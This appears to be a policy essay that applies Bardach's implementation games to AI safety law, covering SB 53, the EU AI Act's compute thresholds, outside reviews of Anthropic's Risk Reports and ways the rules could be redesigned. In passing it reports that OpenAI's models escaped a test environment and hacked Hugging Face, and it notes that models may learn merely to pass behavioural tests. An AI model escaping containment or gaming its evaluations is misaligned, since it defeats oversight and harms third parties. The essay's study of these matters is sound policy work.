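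Anthropic, by contrast, meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Calvin's criticism that the compliance framework is weaker and contains no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends it as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right about its contents, this is the closest of these cases to lawful avoidance. Anthropic would still have to follow a published framework, but it could keep some of its more ambitious promises voluntary. SB 53 may encourage this, because a developer that puts an ambitious promise in its legal framework risks accusations like the one against OpenAI.

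Companies have also tried to influence the law itself. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 before it passed, which falls outside Bardach's subject because his games begin after a law is adopted. In August 2026, OpenAI called for the law to go further. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that stricter rules might protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors, and might reassure regulators and investors after its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Bardach wrote that firms often turn regulation to their own advantage, but OpenAI might also have changed its mind after such a serious incident.

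Anthropic supported SB 53, and Amodei says it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But a bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress, which leaked in 2026, would override significant parts of state law. Calvin objects that it would also set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous system. As Calvin describes it, the bill resembles the manoeuvre of putting a heavy burden of proof on the regulator. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than a rival federal bill in some ways and weaker in others, and Amodei has accepted that Anthropic could have handled it better.

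### What outside reviewers can check

Most evidence about whether a developer follows its framework comes from the developer itself. Anthropic has let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, review parts of its Risk Reports, and the results show that such reviews depend heavily on the terms of access.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. They worked only from the internal version of the August 2026 report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from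 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

These reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion and see what the public version left out, but they could not check whether the internal report was accurate or complete.

METR had much more access for a second project, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers cannot easily judge this for themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,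 according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

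Review can also lead a company to improve its report. METR thought the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. When METR (2026) published its review in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the report. It released its original and updated reviews together so that readers could compare them.

More access would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and a model that does well on a behavioural test may have learned only to pass it. To expose Tokenism, an overseer needs to know what real compliance looks like, which nobody yet knows for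 some of these risks.

Self-reporting has nevertheless revealed at least one serious lapse. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. In its August report, it disclosed that these filters had not run on its contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026, a gap that covered 133 million chats according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This looks more like an operational failure than a game, since it is hard to see what Anthropic stood to gain. The August report was one of the Risk Reports that Anthropic had introduced when it dropped the promise to pause.

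### Which of Bardach's games appear

The clearest manoeuvre in the record is that developers shape the standards that apply to them by writing and revising their own frameworks and deciding what ambiguous passages mean. This has the same effect as part of Bardach's game Keeping the Peace. But legislators gave companies much of this power when they built the law around company frameworks, so the manoeuvre is not evidence of regulatory capture.

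The evidence for Tokenism is only suggestive, since it consists mostly of missing documents. The evidence is also only suggestive for Odd Man Out, in which a player keeps its own exit open while drawing others into taking on burdens. Anthropic hoped that its framework would lead rivals to adopt similar ones, and its own framework had an escape clause. But the clause was public, and there is no sign that Anthropic meant to trap its rivals. Its stated reasons are closer to those of Bardach's suppliers who wait to see what the others will do.

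None of these cases shows a company installing sympathisers at an enforcement agency or getting the penalties for violations reduced. None involves the games over public money, such as Pork Barrel and Budget. The lack of cases about appointments is weaker evidence that companies don't try to influence them, because these sources cover company documents and public quarrels, and a quiet campaign over who runs an agency would leave little trace in either.

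## A worked example using a rule triggered by training compute

Some laws apply their strictest safety duties only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A compute threshold is practical because developers can estimate the figure before training begins, and models trained with more computation have usually been more capable. It is also a convenient test case for Bardach's method because the rule is short and the regulated companies calculate the number it depends on.

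### What the thresholds trigger and how developers count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion arithmetic steps. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it must prove this and cannot cite its own safeguards as the reason. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reported in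 *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The law's framework duty applies only to developers that have trained a model above this threshold and meet the law's revenue test, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

The Commission's guidelines describe two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 10,000 chips that run for 60 days at 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations per second perform about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The other starts from the model and, for many large language models, gives a total of roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the numbers the model learns) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its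 training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens takes about 2.0 × 10^25 operations to train, twice the EU's threshold.

Developers must count the main training run, fine-tuning, and the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even data they later discard. They need not count safety evaluations or exploratory research. If they train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation, they need not count the larger model's training. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's own best judgement. California's count also includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

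### Who controls what the rule needs

Bardach's designer would now list the program elements and the people who could supply them.

| Program element | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| A count of operations | The developer |
| A check on the count | The regulator can ask questions, but the developer and any company that rents it chips hold the records |
| An agency with staff | In the EU, the Commission and the institutions that set its budget; in California, the Attorney General and the legislature |
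| Power to change the number | In the EU, the Commission, through secondary legislation; in California, the legislature |

Davis Wright Tremaine describes SB 53's definitions as due for annual updating, but a state department only recommends changes, which the legislature must pass. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have let a new state body set the compute threshold from 2027, according to a California Assembly analysis. The EU's threshold is less rigid than it looks, because the Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

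### Developers will have stayed below the line

*By December 2028, three mid-sized developers will have released models just under the EU's threshold. One will have ended its training run early. Another will have trained a much larger model, kept it for internal use and released only a smaller one distilled from it. The last will have reported 9.5 × 10^24 operations for a model that really took 1.2 × 10^25, and the gap will have fallen within the 30% margin.*

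Ending a run early and distilling are lawful ways to avoid the rule. The low estimate is a breach if the developer chose it on purpose, because the guidelines ask for the developer's best judgement. An outsider would struggle to prove intent, though. The story is most plausible for companies already close to the compute threshold. A company competing to build the most capable model would usually lose more by cutting its training compute than it would save on compliance.

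Firms in other industries respond to thresholds. Many French labour laws start to bind when a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far fewer firms just above that size than just below it. They estimated that the laws' cost to firms was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. Some firms may have under-reported their staff instead of staying small, which would be a breach rather than lawful avoidance. The comparison with AI is loose because a firm can do without a fiftieth employee more easily than an AI developer can do without a large part of its training run, although distillation narrows that difference.

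### The agency will have been unable to check

*By December 2028, a developer will have told the Commission that its newest model took 9.6 × 10^24 operations. The few officials able to examine the claim will have been busy with a hacking incident and will have accepted a four-page estimate. A former employee will then have told a newspaper that the real figure was twice as high, and the Commission will have had no records with which to settle the matter.*

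Much of this story is already true. Stan put the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 people just before enforcement began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the AI Office's safety unit had about 40 people and that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that several advocacy groups wrote to EU leaders in November. They said the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to verify claims about compute. These groups want stricter enforcement, but their description fits the guidelines, which let developers choose how to estimate compute.

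A regulator could check a figure by comparing the two ways of counting. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, suggests this along with whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing clusters. Suppose the developer of the 200-billion-parameter model above claims to have used 8 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion. The model-based formula then gives 9.6 × 10^24, just under the threshold, but the chip records still give 2.1 × 10^25. An inspector who can see the chip records could ask the developer to explain the gap. The gap alone would not prove cheating, since some of the chips' work may have gone on experiments that the developer need not count.

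*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a more thorough system, in which companies log all their computing work for auditors. Dean and Larsen designed it to verify an agreed slowdown in AI research, and think a basic version would fail against companies determined to cheat. They argue that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%. That would be much tighter than the EU's 30% margin, but it is their own estimate of how the system would perform.

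### The number will have gone stale

*By December 2028, California's threshold will still have been 10^26. Every developer will have counted honestly, and nobody will have planned a training run around the law. A start-up will nevertheless have trained a model with the abilities that worried legislators in 2025, using so little computation that SB 53 did not apply.*

This failure results from improvements in training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many models and tests on a single scale of capability and estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^26 / 6^t after t years, which is about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The compute needed would fall below the EU's lower threshold after about 15 months.

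The result depends heavily on how fast training efficiency grows. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

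| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until the capability needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| 3 times (illustrative) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 1.9 times | 5.3 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 years |

The lowest rate is probably too low for the largest models. Patel and Han's runs used at most 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than California's threshold, and they left out reinforcement learning. Many improvements also help more at larger scales, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. But even at the lowest rate, the compute needed for a capability that starts exactly at California's threshold falls below it almost immediately, and a slower rate only gives legislators more time before the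 gap becomes large.

Anthropic's figures suggest that the gap already exists. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote in December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic appears to have counted operations much as SB 53 does. Anthropic may have trained other models above the threshold. But a rival that matched these Claude models with the same computation, and never used more on any model, would have no obligations under SB 53, whatever its revenue.

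Kaplan also wrote that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computation Anthropic uses. If legislators relied on such estimates, California's threshold may have been too high from the start. There is no sign in Kaplan's account that Anthropic was aiming for the threshold, and he attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

A designer who searched Bardach's games only for cheats would miss this failure, because no player causes it. The designer could catch it by following Bardach's instruction to check the theory behind a policy, which here is that computation tracks danger. The California legislature anticipated the problem in *California SB 53* (2025), warning that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". In Bardach's terms, it left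 an essential program element for a future legislature to supply. By then, the companies exempt under the old threshold will have a reason to defend it, and the game Bardach calls Keeping the Peace can begin.

The threshold can also catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, although this forecast may share the overestimates that Kaplan describes. Erben and colleagues think a threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Raising the threshold would shorten the list but also exempt more of the cheap, capable models that the start-up in the scenario represents, so no single number can solve both problems.

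### Redesigning the rule

A better rule could work in two stages. Developers would notify the agency if they trained a model using more than a set amount of compute or spent more than a set sum on AI research. Research spending is a better measure than revenue because a well-funded start-up may have no sales. Those developers' models would then all be given the same tests, and the costly duties would apply to any model that showed a listed dangerous ability.

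| Repair | Failure it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notification based on research spending | Developers stay below the compute line | Large companies must report harmless models, and a small company with cheap methods may still escape |
| Duties based on tested capability | The number goes stale | Tests are expensive and often ambiguous, and the final results arrive only after training |
| A fixed date for reviewing the compute line, with an automatic cut if the agency misses it | The number goes stale | Developers cannot plan far ahead, and a lower line catches more harmless models |
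| Outside inspection of chip records | The agency cannot check | Inspectors need money, scarce expertise and access to trade secrets |

The compute threshold remains as a first filter because it is the only one of these triggers that can flag a particular model before training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper, also recommends this role for it, followed by evaluations and risk assessments to determine which safeguards a model needs.

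Replacing compute with another measure of training would not remove the need for tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before it is trained to be useful. Kaplan replied with figures that Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored only 137. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

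The tests should also look for dangers that don't depend on how a model compares with others. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission's guidelines confirm that this level will change. Under this relative standard, a model that helps people build weapons could eventually drop out of the class because newer models are better at it, even though it is no safer than before. A list of specific dangerous abilities avoids this, but someone has to keep the list up to date.

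### Playing the games again

The new rule shifts the games to the tests. In Keeping the Peace, developers would try to have the pass mark set above what their current models can do. They would be well placed to do this because they know more about testing than the agency does. In Tokenism, a developer would run every required test but make little effort to draw out the model's full abilities. Outside testers with proper access could prevent this, but the agency would depend on them, which invites Easy Money, where contractors are unqualified or overpriced. According to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, the state's new audit laws set up a certification scheme for independent AI auditors, but the full registry is not due until January 2029.

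An agency told to review the compute threshold may be tempted to play Not Our Problem, especially if it gets no budget for the work. The automatic cut is meant to prevent this. If officials do nothing, the threshold falls, and the companies it newly covers will demand a proper review. A designer who expects this lobbying can use it to make the agency carry out the review.

Rivalry between companies may help too. A large developer that already bears the costly duties would like its cheaper competitors to bear them as well, so the rule could let any covered company ask the agency to test a rival's model. Bardach recommends this kind of pairing, but large companies could use it to harass small ones. The agency would need funding for staff to read the requests and the power to dismiss weak ones.

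If the revised rule covered only released models, a developer could also avoid it by using its most capable model only in-house. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it was unclear whether the AI Act applied, because the Act generally exempts testing before release, according to the *New York Times* report that Uuk summarises. The revised rule would have to cover internal use, which would mean inspecting work that companies guard closely.

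The new version can also become outdated. Ho and colleagues note that models outgrow most AI benchmarks within years or even months. Once every new model passes a test, the test no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones, and the agency needs a harder one. The review would therefore have to cover the tests as well as the compute line, which would take a larger budget than reviewing one number.

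### Asking for a story of success

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, recommends a related exercise in which anyone proposing an AI policy writes a plausible, concrete story where the policy makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether everyone in the story is already acting in their own best interest. The group treats being unable to write such a story as a serious warning about the policy, but considers a story that works only a minimum test.

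The group lists several weaknesses this can expose. Some proposals are little more than appeals to agreeable values, such as calls for "democratic" development of advanced AI. Others rely on a bad analogy or on someone failing to follow their incentives. A policy may also miss the main problem. In the group's example, two companies are racing to build AI systems they may not be able to control, and a law making developers liable for harm does little to change what either does next. The group accepts that liability could help in other scenarios or as part of a larger package.

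Its members say the method changed their own plans. While writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, they realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not yet exist. They added, earlier in the story, a crash program to develop it, and gave this work a higher priority in their policy recommendations. The example is useful but limited, because the people who invented the method were judging their own story. They also warn that a detailed story can make its writers overconfident and too attached to one version of the future.

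Like Bardach, the AI Futures Project assumes that people follow their incentives, but it considers its exercise most useful for grand plans involving governments and rival companies. Bardach starts with a particular policy and asks who must supply each part of it. He also begins from a failure, while the AI Futures Project looks for where a success story stops being believable.

For the compute rule, the success story is a useful extra check. Its writer has to describe how the law caught a dangerous model in 2028, including how much computation the model's training used. If a realistic figure is 3 × 10^24 operations, the law would miss the model under either threshold, unless the Commission noticed the model and designated it. The writer can find an outdated threshold this way without suspecting anyone of cheating. The success story is less likely to reveal that an agency has only 36 people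 to do the work, because a writer who wants the policy to succeed can easily assume enough staff.
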